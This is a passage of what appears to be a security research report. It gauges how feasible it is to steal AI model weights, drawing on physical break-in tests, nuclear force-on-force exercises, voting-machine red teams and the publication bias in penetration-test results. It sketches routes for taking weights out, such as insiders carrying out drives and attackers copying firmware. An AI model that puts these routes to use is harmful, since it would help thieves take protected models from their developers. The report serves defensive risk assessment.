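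The investigators tried a door when they noticed an opportunity, so the 16 sites where they tried were probably easier to enter than the 14 where they did not. The 50 percent rate is therefore likely to be too high for VA sites in general. All five locked doors stopped the investigators, who had not prepared for each building. A team that had studied the site, copied a badge or invented a reason to be there might have passed some of those doors, so the result is weak evidence about prepared intruders.

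A shortage of guards probably contributed to the results. The investigators saw no security personnel in nine of the 26 alcohol tests. VA's inspector general found that 58 percent of the department's medical facilities reported a severe shortage of police officers in fiscal 2025, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze*. VA told the magazine it had worked to reclassify the jobs so it could pay officers more.

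Known weaknesses also went unfixed, as they did in the network tests of weapon systems and banks. In risk assessments from fiscal 2023 to March 2025, VA identified 3,609 vulnerabilities at medical facilities and recommended a fix for each. For more than 80 percent of the recommendations, VA had not recorded whether it would act.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, tests their guards in force-on-force exercises. It inspects each plant every three years and normally runs two exercises per inspection.

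The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes how an inspection works. Inspectors first tour the site, study its defences and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force carries these out with simulated weapons and explosives. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the pool of spent fuel. A second group of guards, who know about the exercise, defends against the mock attack while the site's normal guards stay on duty.

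The 2024 results come from the previous edition, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, and the 2023 results come from the NRC's report for that year.

| Year | Exercises | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The guards were ineffective in 3 of 106 exercises, or about 3 percent. Earlier results were similarly good, with guards ineffective in 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 exercises in the years from 2018 to 2022.

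The NRC rates an exercise "ineffective" when the guards fail to show that they can carry out the site's approved protective strategy. "Marginal" means that the guards saved the target as a whole but the attackers first "destroyed" part of it. Most ineffective exercises therefore probably ended with the attackers reaching everything they needed, but the definition also covers guards who departed from their plan. An exercise can be indeterminate even if the guards stopped the attack, for example because they used methods that conflicted with their training.

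The attackers' strength is also fixed. The NRC bases it on a "design-basis threat", a set of attacker characteristics, equipment and tactics that every site must be able to withstand. The exercises show whether a site can stop that threat, but not whether it could stop a larger force.

The NRC tests protection against theft at only two sites, fuel facilities in Virginia and Tennessee that handle highly enriched uranium. Guards there must prevent theft as well as sabotage. Theft should be harder than sabotage because a thief has to get out with the material, not just reach it. The NRC inspected one of these facilities in 2024 and one in 2025, but its public reports combine their results with those of the power plants.

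Future results may be harder to interpret. After the 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC plans to stop running the exercises itself and instead observe a single one run by the operator. An operator that helps design its own test has a reason to make it easier to pass.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Target | What the tester had to do | Tests | Tester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal buildings, 2009 | Carry bomb components past guards | 10 | 100% |
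| Federal buildings, fiscal 2020–2023 | Carry a prohibited item past guards | 488 | About half |
| Federal buildings, 2024 | Carry a prohibited item past guards | 27 | 48% |
| Veterans' facilities, 2025 | Carry in a blade, usually with no screening | 30 | 100% |
| Veterans' facilities, 2025 | Enter a nonpublic area | 16 | 50% |
| Court buildings, fiscal 2013 | Bypass screening or carry in a prohibited item | 628 | 8% |
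| Nuclear sites, 2023–2025 | Fight past armed guards | 106 | About 3% (guards ineffective) |

Searching bags is hard because almost every bag is harmless. A guard has little time to spot one unusual object, with no sign that an attack is under way, and a single lapse can let it through. Working conditions can make this harder, as at one building GAO visited for its 2015 report, where glare interfered with the screening of visitors. The court results suggest that better training and equipment help, but the attacker still chooses the object and how to hide it.

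Keeping people out of a room is simpler, because a locked door works without anyone's attention. Locked doors were the only barrier at the veterans' sites that stopped the investigators before they got in. Where the door was open, security depended on an employee noticing a stranger and speaking up, which happened at only two sites.

Guards facing an armed attack have an advantage over screeners because they know the attack is happening once it starts. At a nuclear site, the guards have rehearsed positions and a plan for that particular building. The attackers have to succeed at every stage, so guards who miss the first sign of them can still stop them before they reach enough of the equipment.

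Security budgets also affect the results. US regulations require nuclear sites to maintain a force that can defeat a specified attacker, while a hospital has to pay for guards from the same budget as patient care. The 3 percent figure shows what a site can achieve when the law requires it, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from an ordinary company.

### Which results fit an office, and which a data centre?

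An AI developer's office most resembles the staff areas of the veterans' hospitals. Many people work there, visitors and contractors come and go, and security depends partly on employees who are reluctant to challenge someone who seems to belong. But an office is usually closed to the public, so a stranger should attract more attention there than in a hospital. An improvised attempt to get in would probably succeed less than half the time, though a team with a good cover story might do better.

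Bag searches matter little at an office, because everyone carries a laptop and a phone and an intruder can carry the tools for attacking a computer openly. Offices seldom need to hold a full copy of the weights, so an intruder would still have to find a way to reach them from there, such as an unlocked computer whose owner can log in to the training cluster. GAO's investigators reached staff offices but did not have to find a particular machine or take anything away, so their eight successes cover only the first step of such a theft.

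A data centre has much less reason to let people in. Its operator can lock every door and check each visitor against a short list, so an intruder would face several barriers like the five that held at the veterans' sites. None of the tests of hospitals, courts or federal buildings required testers to get through a series of such barriers, so the chance of entering a well-run data centre is largely unmeasured.

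The screening results matter more for people with a legitimate reason to be inside, such as technicians and cleaners. One of them might carry in a small device to attach to a server, or carry out a storage drive. Both can be smaller than the batons that guards at federal buildings often missed, and neither would look out of place among servers. To catch a stolen drive, a guard would need a record of which drives were supposed to leave the building, as well as an X-ray machine. But data-centre guards have far fewer people to search than guards at a public building, so they can search each one more thoroughly.

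The nuclear results apply only to a data centre with an armed force that trains against a defined attacker. They suggest that such a force could stop most raids of the size it had prepared for. But the mock attackers at nuclear sites try to fight their way in, while a thief who wants to copy weights has good reason to avoid a fight and would find an employee's badge more useful than a weapon. The force-on-force results do not show how often guards would notice someone using another person's badge.

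## What did small expert teams find in certified voting machines?

In 2007, California gave small university-led teams a few weeks with three officially certified voting systems, and the teams compromised all three. Tests like these show how well a machine's own protections work once an intruder has gotten past any guards and locked doors.

The machines' makers and dozens of local election officials called the tests unrealistic because they left out the procedures used in a real election. The dispute also matters for the RAND ratings that assume a particular defence is in place.

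### Three systems and a few weeks

Debra Bowen, the California Secretary of State responsible for approving voting equipment, hired the University of California to examine systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Each combined polling-place machines with central computers that prepared the ballots and added up the votes. About 9 million of the state's 15.7 million registered voters used one of these systems, according to UC Santa Barbara.

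The project cost $1.8 million (Yamamura, 2007, *Sacramento Bee*) and involved 42 researchers. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at UC Davis, ran the red teams, and David Wagner of UC Berkeley ran the source code reviews. According to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, one red team of eight attacked both the Diebold and Hart systems, and another eight people attacked Sequoia's.

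The source-code teams had between four and eight members each. The Sequoia team had about six weeks to review more than 800,000 lines of code, according to Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007), *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*. The reviewers worked in a locked room in Berkeley without any voting machines, which were in Sacramento for the red teams to attack.

*Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) states that the teams showed they could compromise all three voting systems. The rules of engagement for these tests covered insiders, who could reach every part of a system, and outsiders such as voters and poll workers. They also assumed that an attacker knew every detail of the system, including the source code. The teams did not account for procedures that a county might use to make up for weak technology.

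The Sequoia red team's eight members worked for four weeks, from 12 June to 10 July, which falls within OC3 by RAND's measure. The project's $1.8 million exceeds OC3's $1 million limit, but that sum covered more than the red teams.

The teams probably missed some flaws. Bishop complained that the state refused to move the 20 July deadline and that some documents arrived only on 13 July, too late for the red teams to use. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier warned that if the machines had been somewhat better, a vendor could have stalled for a few weeks, and the state might then have declared the vendor's system secure because it had survived rigorous testing.

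### Weak software, locks and seals

The most serious weaknesses let an attacker replace a machine's firmware, its built-in software. On Sequoia's touchscreen machines, the red team did this by tampering with the cartridge that officials use to load the ballot. The machine gave no visible sign of the change, and officials had no reliable way to check which firmware it was running. The team's firmware counted votes correctly in pre-election test mode and altered them once voting began, as Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues describe in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*.

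The machines' encryption was often useless. Sequoia had built its secret keys permanently into its products, and apparently used the same keys in every machine it sold. Anyone who got a similar machine, even outside California, could therefore extract the keys protecting elections in every California county that used the system. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Hart had left out encryption in some places.

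One compromised machine could also infect others. After an election, polling-place machines or their memory cards went back to the county's central computers. Those computers could pick up malicious code and pass it to every machine at the next election. *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007) reports that on some systems, a voter could start this process in under a minute while voting.

Physical protection was little better. The red team easily bypassed the seals that Sequoia's own representatives had fitted to the touchscreen machines, and got into other important parts by undoing a few screws. *An Experience in Testing the Security of Real-world Electronic Voting Systems* (Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues) cites an earlier Princeton study, which found that an ordinary furniture key opened the door protecting a voting machine's memory card.

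Most of these attacks were meant to change votes, whereas a thief of model weights wants to copy a file. The closest parallel is that the Sequoia red team, while preparing its attacks, copied the firmware out of a voting machine. The team worked out how the firmware functioned and modified it, and reported that none of its attacks required the source code. A small team that can keep a device for a few weeks may therefore be able to extract what the maker stored inside.

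### Why had certification missed this?

The companies that certified voting systems mostly checked that the machines worked and that voters, including disabled voters, could use them. They did no substantial security testing, according to Balzarotti and colleagues. The vendors paid for the certification, and the results stayed private.

Specialists had also examined some of the systems and approved them. In 2006, consultants working for Alameda County noted Sequoia's fixed keys and other weaknesses that the California teams reported a year later, but they called the system "inherently secure" because they expected the county's procedures to make up for its faults. Hart had hired a security firm to review its system and made several changes in response, according to *An Analysis of the Hart Intercivic DAU eSlate*.

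The computer scientist Ed Felten noted after reading the code reviews that the three vendors had made strikingly similar mistakes. The failure of all three systems is therefore weaker evidence about certified products in general, because it may reflect one industry's habits and one poor certification scheme. A stricter scheme might better predict how well a product resists attack.

### Were the tests unrealistic?

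Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) told Bowen's office that the red team had attacked the machines without their normal protections: nobody was defending them, officials had not run the usual pre-election checks, and no cameras or audit logs recorded what the attackers did. Stephen Weir, who led the county election officials' association, compared the test to handing a burglar the keys to your house.

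Sequoia proposed that the red team instead attack a mock county that had prepared its machines as the law required. That test would have been a better measure of how likely an attack was to succeed.

Bishop's team described what an attacker would need to succeed, but chose not to estimate that likelihood. It left out procedures because California's 58 counties had at least 58 different sets of them. Millican (2007), in *Numerous media outlets publish misleading attacks on decision to limit electronic voting*, quotes Bishop's reply that voting machines had been sold on eBay, so outsiders could study them too. Bishop also argued that a machine's technical defences exist for when procedures fail.

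Matt Blaze, who led the review of Sequoia's code, responded to the charge of unfairness in *California voting systems code review now released*. Blaze (2007) wrote that the red teams succeeded because the built-in security mechanisms "simply don't work properly", not because the teams cheated. Most of the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes, and they were disturbingly easy to find. He doubted that extra locks and procedures could make the systems secure, because their designers had spread critical functions across equipment that many people handle.

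Blaze's reply shows that the red teams' laboratory conditions cannot explain the faults his team found, since the team found them by reading code. An encryption key that is the same in every machine gives poor protection no matter how carefully a county guards its warehouse.

But the code can't show how often an attack on a real election would succeed. Blaze and colleagues acknowledge that whether the flaws were practical threats depended heavily on each county's controls, which they had not examined. They add that the designers of the locks and seals seemed to have assumed the software was much sounder than it was. The reviewers of Hart's code thought that checking the paper trail by hand would stop some of their attacks, according to the California Secretary of State (2007).

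Some of Sequoia's rebuttals don't hold up. It said that election computers should never run programs automatically from an inserted drive, yet it had supplied the tested computer and configured it to do so. It also said that nobody could remove a tamper-evident seal without leaving a trace, but the red team reported bypassing seals that Sequoia's staff had applied. The public report doesn't say whether an alert official would have noticed the bypass.

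Sequoia's argument about scale was stronger. Replacing a memory card overnight changes the votes on only one machine, and doing the same to hundreds would take a large, conspicuous effort. Attacks that spread from a central computer were more dangerous. Sequoia replied that voters would notice a false paper record, while the red team assumed that many voters never look, but neither side had tested whether voters would notice.

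Procedures also protect least against the people who carry them out. *Electronic Voting Machines* (2007), written in Columbia University's computer science department as a response to the vendors, notes that political appointees run most US elections and that any evaluation has to begin by asking who the attacker is. An AI developer has the same problem with a system administrator, who may be the person responsible for checking the logs.

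California's result is therefore best read as three successes in three attempts to defeat a device's own protections, by people with ample access. It does not measure how often attackers would succeed in a real election. It also does not show that the machines were worse than paper because, as the election scholars at Election Updates objected, the red-team reports did not consider attacks on paper or postal ballots.

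Bowen withdrew approval of all three systems on 3 August 2007 and immediately reapproved them with conditions. Each polling place could have only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine, for voters with disabilities, although counties could also use the machines for early voting. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, officials had to stop using any machine that crashed and check all its votes by hand. Bowen relied on procedures, as the vendors had urged, but no longer treated the technology as sound.

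### Ohio and a later Dominion system

Ohio commissioned a similar review, called EVEREST, a few months later. It covered systems from Hart, Diebold (by then renamed Premier) and ES&S, which had failed to submit its system to California in time. Academic teams did their analysis between 1 October and 7 December 2007, according to McDaniel and Butler (2007).

The Santa Barbara researchers who had attacked Sequoia's system also tested ES&S's for Ohio. They found major vulnerabilities in both and combined them into attacks that spread between machines and used social engineering as well as software. Although they had descriptions of the procedures used in real elections, they studied what an attacker could do and did not count attempts against working election offices. After the review, Ohio's systems were recommended for decertification.

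Short tests continued to find problems. In February 2014, three people hired by Freeman, Craft, and McGregor Group (2014) spent five days testing a newer Dominion system, and its developers changed the configuration in response to the team's first findings. However, it is much easier for a system to withstand five days of testing than several months.

### An attack on a live system in Washington

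Much of the argument about laboratories doesn't apply to a test in 2010. Washington DC planned to let overseas voters return their ballots over the internet, and invited the public to attack the system during a mock election. In *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (2012), Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues report that a University of Michigan team gained almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours, changed every vote and uncovered almost every secret ballot.

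The team attacked over the internet while officials were running the system. The officials took nearly two business days to notice, even though the team had left an obvious clue. The city then abandoned online ballot return for that election.

The pilot was new and its source code was public, so the result is weak evidence about established systems. But the attackers didn't need physical access to a machine. A server that customers can reach over the internet, such as one that runs an AI model, is open to this kind of attack even if nobody steals hardware and no guard makes a mistake.

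### What counts as access in Georgia?

The same dispute resumed over the touchscreen machines that Georgia bought from Dominion. J. Alex Halderman, who had worked on both the California review and the Washington test, examined one with Drew Springall for plaintiffs suing the state. They described several ways to alter votes, including one that could spread malicious software from a county's central system to its voting machines. In a post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Halderman concluded that new election equipment was no more secure than equipment from earlier decades.

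CISA's June 2022 advisory on the machines listed nine vulnerabilities but reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election.

MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation working for Dominion, did not dispute that the attacks could work in a laboratory, but argued that each required access attackers do not have in practice. It judged that five of the six proposed attacks could affect only one device at a time and too few votes to matter. The sixth could spread, but MITRE considered it infeasible because officials control access to Dominion's software and hardware.

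Events in Coffee County, Georgia, had already undermined that assumption. In January 2021, local officials let staff from a data-forensics firm hired by allies of Donald Trump into the elections office, where they copied protected Dominion election software. They needed no technical skill to get in. Nobody has shown that the copying changed any votes, but it is closer to stealing model weights than altering a ballot would have been.

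MITRE's argument is therefore reasonable about what a lone outsider could do, but it does little to show that attackers can't get access. Neither Halderman's tests nor MITRE's review measured how often insiders grant it.

### Swiss tests that ended without a breach

Swiss Post, which provides internet voting to some Swiss cantons, has several times invited the public to attack its system. More than 3,000 people registered for the first test, which ran for four weeks in early 2019, and none broke in or manipulated votes. Nobody breached the revised system in another four-week test in 2022.

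These failures show that a public-facing system can withstand many attackers for a few weeks. The number of participants makes the failures look more impressive than they are, because people who register may do little work and the rules excluded methods such as social engineering. Participants also lacked the physical access that California's teams had.

The 2019 test also missed a serious flaw. During the test, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the system's published source code and found an error in the mathematical proof meant to show that nobody had altered the votes. Someone who controlled part of the system could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed the check.

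The flaw doesn't contradict the result of the intrusion test, which covered the outer barrier. Code reviewers found the flaw in a protection meant to work after that barrier had failed, so an outsider would have had to break in before exploiting it. Swiss Post withdrew the system and strengthened it before the 2022 test.

### What this means when a rating assumes a defence

California's certified machines had passwords, encryption and seals, but these protections failed when a small expert team attacked them. A certificate or a list of installed controls is therefore poor evidence that the controls work, at least when the certification didn't include a serious attack on them.

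RAND's low ratings for defeating physical hardware protection assume that the target has such protection. If the experts had in mind hardware that works as designed, the ratings are too low for companies whose hardware has an undiscovered fault. Suppose a protection works at seven companies in ten, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of success where it works and an 80 percent chance where it doesn't. The attacker's chance against a randomly chosen company is then 31 percent, so the rating should be 2 instead of 1.

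The voting-machine results can't supply the real figures for that calculation because they come mainly from products designed with little attention to security. Modern tamper-resistant hardware may be much stronger. A developer can get better evidence by paying a team to attack the exact hardware and software it relies on.

Such a team should have the device in a laboratory, because a real attacker often could too. If a developer uses commercially available servers, a thief can buy the same kind of server, study it for months and practise the attack without entering the data centre. The thief would still need to reach a server that holds the weights, and might have only minutes with it. If the laboratory test finds an attack, a second test at the data centre, with its guards and monitoring in place, would show whether anyone has enough time and access to carry it out.

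## How far does the public record overstate success?

Swiss Post announced its public tests in advance, so the result became known even though nobody broke in. In most break-in tests, the client gets a confidential report, and outsiders hear about the test only if someone decides to publish it. If successful break-ins are more likely to be published than failed attempts, the published success rate will be higher than the true one. This publication bias would be in addition to any difference between the organisations that get tested and those that don't.

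The bias is probably small for programmes that report all their results together, such as CISA's yearly assessments. It could be large for exercises published one at a time, which include most tests in which a team pursued a protected asset.

### How missing failures change the rate

Let p be the true break-in rate, a the chance that a success becomes public, and b the chance that a failure does. The published rate is then:

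pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose teams try to break in 1,000 times, succeeding 400 times and failing 600 times. If half of the successes and 5 percent of the failures become public, readers see 200 successes and 30 failures. The published success rate is then 87 percent, more than twice the true rate of 40 percent. On RAND's scale, a method on the border between a 2 and a 3 would look like a 5.

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If successes and failures were equally likely to become public, a record containing just one test in a hundred would still give the right success rate on average.

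| True rate | Published rate if successes are twice as likely to appear | Published rate if they are ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% |
| 70% | 82% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Selective publication inflates low success rates the most. If successes are ten times as likely to be published as failures, a method that works one time in ten seems to work more than half the time, which would raise its RAND rating from 1 to 3. A method that works nine times in ten can't look much better than it is. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* describes a similar pattern in medicine. Published results were less distorted for antipsychotics, where two-thirds of trials were positive, than for antidepressants, where half were.

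### What happens in a field that counts its failures

Medical researchers can check for this bias because US drug companies must register every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore has the results of failed trials that no journal published. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) used these records to follow 105 antidepressant trials.

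The FDA considered 53 of the 105 trials positive, or 50 percent. Journals published 52 of those 53 but only 25 of the 52 negative or questionable ones, so 68 percent of the published trials were positive. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print because their authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or switched the main outcome, which raised the apparent rate to 81 percent. Another five had abstracts in which the authors concluded that the drug worked, which raised it to 87 percent.

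Positive trials were only about twice as likely to be published as negative ones, but the final figure is as high as in the invented example, which used a ratio of ten. So how people describe their failures can matter as much as whether they publish them.

The problem affects publicly funded research as well as research by drug companies, which have money at stake. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Thirteen remained unpublished, and their treatments had markedly smaller effects than those in the published trials.

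There is much less evidence about security. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of research on finding software flaws, warns that researchers are more likely to publish a tool that improves on earlier ones, but does not measure the effect. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) estimates from a systematic sample of experiments on how people deal with security that most of the published findings are false, although the result depends on assumptions about bias and about how plausible the findings were to begin with.

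Neither covers break-ins. Nobody appears to have followed a set of penetration tests from commissioning to publication, so the values of a and b for such tests are unknown. The drug figures can't be used to estimate them, because a bank that has just been tested has different motives for publishing than a drug company does.

### Who asks for a test, and what they leave out

An organisation that asks for a test may be weaker than average, perhaps because it has recently had a scare, or more careful than average, because it has the staff to act on the findings. CISA's published cases suggest that at least some volunteers are careful. The infrastructure operator that CISA tested in 2022 had requested the test, and CISA credited it with a mature cyber posture. Bennet reports that both organisations in the 2026 advisory also requested their tests, including the water utility that isolated the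 testing team within minutes.

Suppose half of all organisations are careful, and that teams get into 30 percent of the careful ones and 70 percent of the rest. The true success rate is then 50 percent. If the careful organisations are three times as likely to ask for a test, teams will succeed in 40 percent of tests. If the careless ones are three times as likely to ask, teams will succeed in 60 percent. Volunteering can therefore raise or lower the measured rate, but in this example it distorts the rate much less than the absence of failed tests from the public record does, because organisations volunteer before they know the result.

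Compulsory tests, such as those of US nuclear plants and the EU's largest banks, avoid the problem.

The choice of systems to test also affects the break-in rate. A client may exclude an old server because testing could crash it, which lowers the rate even though a thief would be free to attack that server. A test that excludes the best-protected systems gives too high a rate if people apply the result to the whole organisation, as one account of Eligible Receiver did.

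Testers' choices can also affect the record. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) describe how researchers' choices affect public databases of software flaws, including two that they maintained. In August 2008, a single researcher looking for one type of flaw caused a spike that stood out in ten years of records, even though the software had not suddenly become worse. Figures on which methods work best in break-in tests have the same weakness, because they partly reflect which methods testers like to try.

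### Which results get written up

CISA published its red-team advisories in coordination with the organisations it tested. An organisation that did very badly may not want its story told, even anonymously, which would lower the published success rate for red teams. But CISA publishes the advisories to teach defenders, who can learn more from a long successful attack than from one that failed on the first day. The second effect is probably stronger, so the advisories are likely to overstate how often red teams succeed.

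CISA's teams reached a sensitive system at three of the five organisations in the advisories. If CISA were six times as likely to publish an exercise with that outcome, the true success rate across all its exercises would be 20 percent, the border between RAND ratings of 1 and 2. There is no evidence that the ratio is that high. CISA did publish two exercises in which outside attackers failed to reach the most sensitive systems, but five selected cases can't rule it out.

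Successes can also go unreported. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, then began keeping his findings private to give his new business an advantage. Companies that sell zero-days have the same incentive.

A published account can also make a partial failure sound like a success. CISA's announcement of the 2022 test results reported that the team had gained lasting access, moved between sites and entered systems "adjacent to" the sensitive ones. The advisory itself adds that the team reached neither of its two targets, so someone who read only the announcement could easily think the attackers had succeeded. Changing the main outcome in the antidepressant trials was more serious, because readers of those articles could not have discovered the change without the FDA's records.

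Even accurately reported success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates for attacks that try to make AI models misbehave are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement. In their analogy, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The same mistake is often easy to make with break-in rates. A two-week test counts as a success if any of dozens of attempts works, so its success rate should be far higher than that of a single phishing email.

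Some recording errors make targets look safer than they are. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of penetration testing with AI language models, found that most automated testing tools record an attempt as a failure when they can't score it, for example because a call crashed or an AI provider blocked the response. If real successes are harder to score than real failures, the success rate comes out too low, and the missing successes tend to be the most severe ones. Scoring errors can also inflate the success rate. In one of the review's illustrations, an automatic scorer marks 330 of 1,000 attempts as successes, but only 45 of those 330 are genuine.

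### Secrets, leaks and headlines

Classification probably lowers the published break-in rate. Governments have most reason to hide results that would help an enemy, so the worst defeats may never become public. Withholding only the details of tests distorts the rate less. For example, GAO removed sensitive information from the public version of its 2025 report on federal guards, but still published how many tests it ran and how often the guards missed the prohibited item.

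Leaks have the opposite effect, because tests that defenders fail seem more likely to be leaked. It is very unlikely that anyone would have leaked the 2015 results for airport screeners if the failure rate had not been so shocking. The figure could therefore be accurate for those tests but unrepresentative of airport tests in general. Similarly, the participants who campaigned to declassify Eligible Receiver would have had little reason to do so if the defenders had won.

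The press then reports selectively on what is public. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* states in its headline that nobody noticed for five months, although the agency's administrators had spent weeks investigating the odd traffic. Coverage of the 2026 advisory by WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, was also selective. WaterISAC announced "encouraging results" in its headline, and it had an obvious reason to emphasise the utility's success.

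The earlier bias grows when people repeat accounts of successes more often than accounts of failures. De Vries and colleagues found that researchers cited positive antidepressant trials about three times as often as negative ones. If people repeated successful break-ins three times as often as failed ones, the 87 percent in the first example would become 95 percent for someone who relied on those repeated accounts. Reading the original reports removes this added distortion, but it doesn't reveal unpublished results.

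### How to bound the true rate

Knowing the total number of tests makes it possible to bound the success rate even when some results are missing. Counting every missing result as a failure gives the lowest possible rate, and counting every one as a success gives the highest. The difference between the two rates equals the share of tests with missing results.

In the FPS tests at federal buildings, guards missed the item in roughly 244 of the 488 tests that GAO could use. GAO discarded another 41 tests because of poor records. If guards found the item in all 41, the overall miss rate would be 46 percent, and if they missed it in all 41, the rate would be 54 percent. The discarded tests therefore don't change the conclusion that guards miss about half of the items.

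CISA does not appear to publish the total number of red-team exercises it has run. If it had run 20, the three successes and two failures it has published would put the true success rate anywhere between 15 and 90 percent, a range too wide to be much use. If it had run only seven, the range would be 43 to 71 percent. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal from the total, and publishing it would not identify any organisation.

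The Pentagon reports how many assessments it runs each year but not how many the red teams won, so their success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The Dutch central bank says only that red teams "mostly" succeeded, but that is still more informative.

These bounds hold regardless of why results are missing, but they apply only to the tests that took place. A small or unusual sample would add uncertainty about other organisations.

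### Why a failed break-in proves so little

Failed attacks may also go unpublished because they are hard to interpret. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, uses passwords as an example. If a thief guesses a password, it was not secure, but years without a correct guess don't prove that it is secure, because the theft may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

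Similarly, a successful attack can show that a security measure is insufficient, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary. That would require finding a system that is secure without it, and no observation can establish that a system is secure. A list of recommended measures can therefore grow as new attacks are found, but no evidence can justify removing a measure from it. Comparing organisations with and without a measure may not help either. In Herley's analogy, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.

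Repeated break-ins at companies that meet one of RAND's security benchmarks would show that the benchmark's measures aren't enough. But failed break-ins at a company that skips one of those measures wouldn't show that the measure is unnecessary, because a later attacker might still exploit the gap.

The feasibility ratings are easier to test. Herley accepts that a claim can be refuted if it states a time period and the conditions under which it should hold. RAND specifies the attacking team, its time and budget, the target's security, and what counts as success. If a rating gives ten experienced people a better than 80 percent chance of success within several months, a long run of failures by such teams would be strong evidence that the rating is wrong.

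RAND's conditions are less precise about willingness and the strongest attackers. Herley warns against phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. When a team fails to steal weights, it is always possible that the team was less determined or less advanced than the OC5 operation RAND has in mind.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) offers a more hopeful approach to the same problem. It proposes that researchers treat security claims as provisional, as the philosopher Karl Popper treated scientific theories, and refine them whenever someone finds a counterexample. A well-documented failed attack would then be worth publishing, because it would show what the attackers tried and which claim survived.

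### Which sources are least biased?

A programme that publishes every result protects best against publication bias. The NRC comes closest, since it counts every mock attack on a nuclear site, including those the guards lost. CISA's yearly figures also combine results from many organisations, but outsiders have to infer how many tests failed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a budget proposal would cut the CISA team that assesses critical infrastructure and lead to fewer penetration tests, so future figures may draw on fewer results.

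The outcome of a public test is hard to hide if the test was announced in advance, as when Swiss Post and Washington DC invited people to attack their voting systems. But an owner who expects to fail such a test may not hold one, so these tests probably understate how often attackers would succeed. Drug trials suggest that registration helps get negative results published. The unpublished negative antidepressant trials that de Vries and colleagues found had all ended before 2004. Journals published all 25 later trials, including nine negative ones, while pressure to register trials was growing.

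Audits with a stated sample are also fairly reliable. GAO reports how many tests it ran and where, and says the 14 federal buildings it tested do not represent the rest. The main bias comes from the choice of subject. GAO had listed the management of federal property as a high-risk area since 2003, and Congress asks for audits where it suspects a problem. The results may overstate how badly guards perform elsewhere, but GAO could not choose its 27 tests based on their results.

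A single case report, such as a CISA advisory, is good evidence that an attack is possible and often explains how it worked. It can't show how often such attacks succeed, and neither can a collection of reports unless someone knows how many tests are missing from it.

Vendor statistics are the most exposed to this bias, because the seller chooses which projects to count. But we can still estimate how strong the bias would have to be to explain a result. Positive Technologies' figures for 2023 imply that its teams got into 26 of 27 networks. If the true success rate among its clients were only 50 percent, the company would have to be 26 times as likely to include a successful project in its statistics as an unsuccessful one.

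## Are test teams stronger or weaker than real attackers?

Even if every test result became public, the break-in rate would describe test teams rather than thieves. The client wants to learn as much as possible in a limited time, so it gives the team help that a thief would not get. The team also obeys limits that a thief would ignore. Most teams are weaker than a state operation, but a team may be weaker or stronger than a criminal gang, depending mainly on how much help the client gives.

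| Condition of the test | Effect on the team's success | Where the difference from a real attack is smallest |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for getting caught | Raises it | Gangs and states beyond the reach of the police |
| Briefing on people and systems | Raises it | Insiders, and states that can gather the same facts |
| Foothold granted at the start | Raises it | Insiders |
| Contacts inside the target who keep the test going | Raises it | Attackers who have recruited a senior employee |
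| Only days or weeks to work | Lowers it | Amateurs and lone professionals |
| Systems off limits | Lowers it | Attackers with an easy route through the systems in scope |
| No bribery, threats or damage | Lowers it | Attackers who rely only on technical flaws |
| Defenders who know the plan | Lowers it | Attackers whose plan has leaked |

### Help from the client

A test team can often carry on after being caught, whereas defenders can cut off a real intruder's access and call the police. Under the ECB's rules for bank tests, if an employee unmistakably detects the testers, the control team (the few people at the bank who know about the test) proposes a way to continue in secret. The control team also stops colleagues from taking steps that a real attack would require, such as alerting law enforcement. Testers can therefore take risks that might end a real operation.

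The bank may also brief the testers on its staff, processes and systems. The ECB reasons that knowledge of an internal network is often the hardest thing to gain legally and ethically. It allows such briefing only if an advanced attacker with more time could have found out the same facts. But it also observes that banks gain more from a test when they share more, which gives them a reason to share freely.

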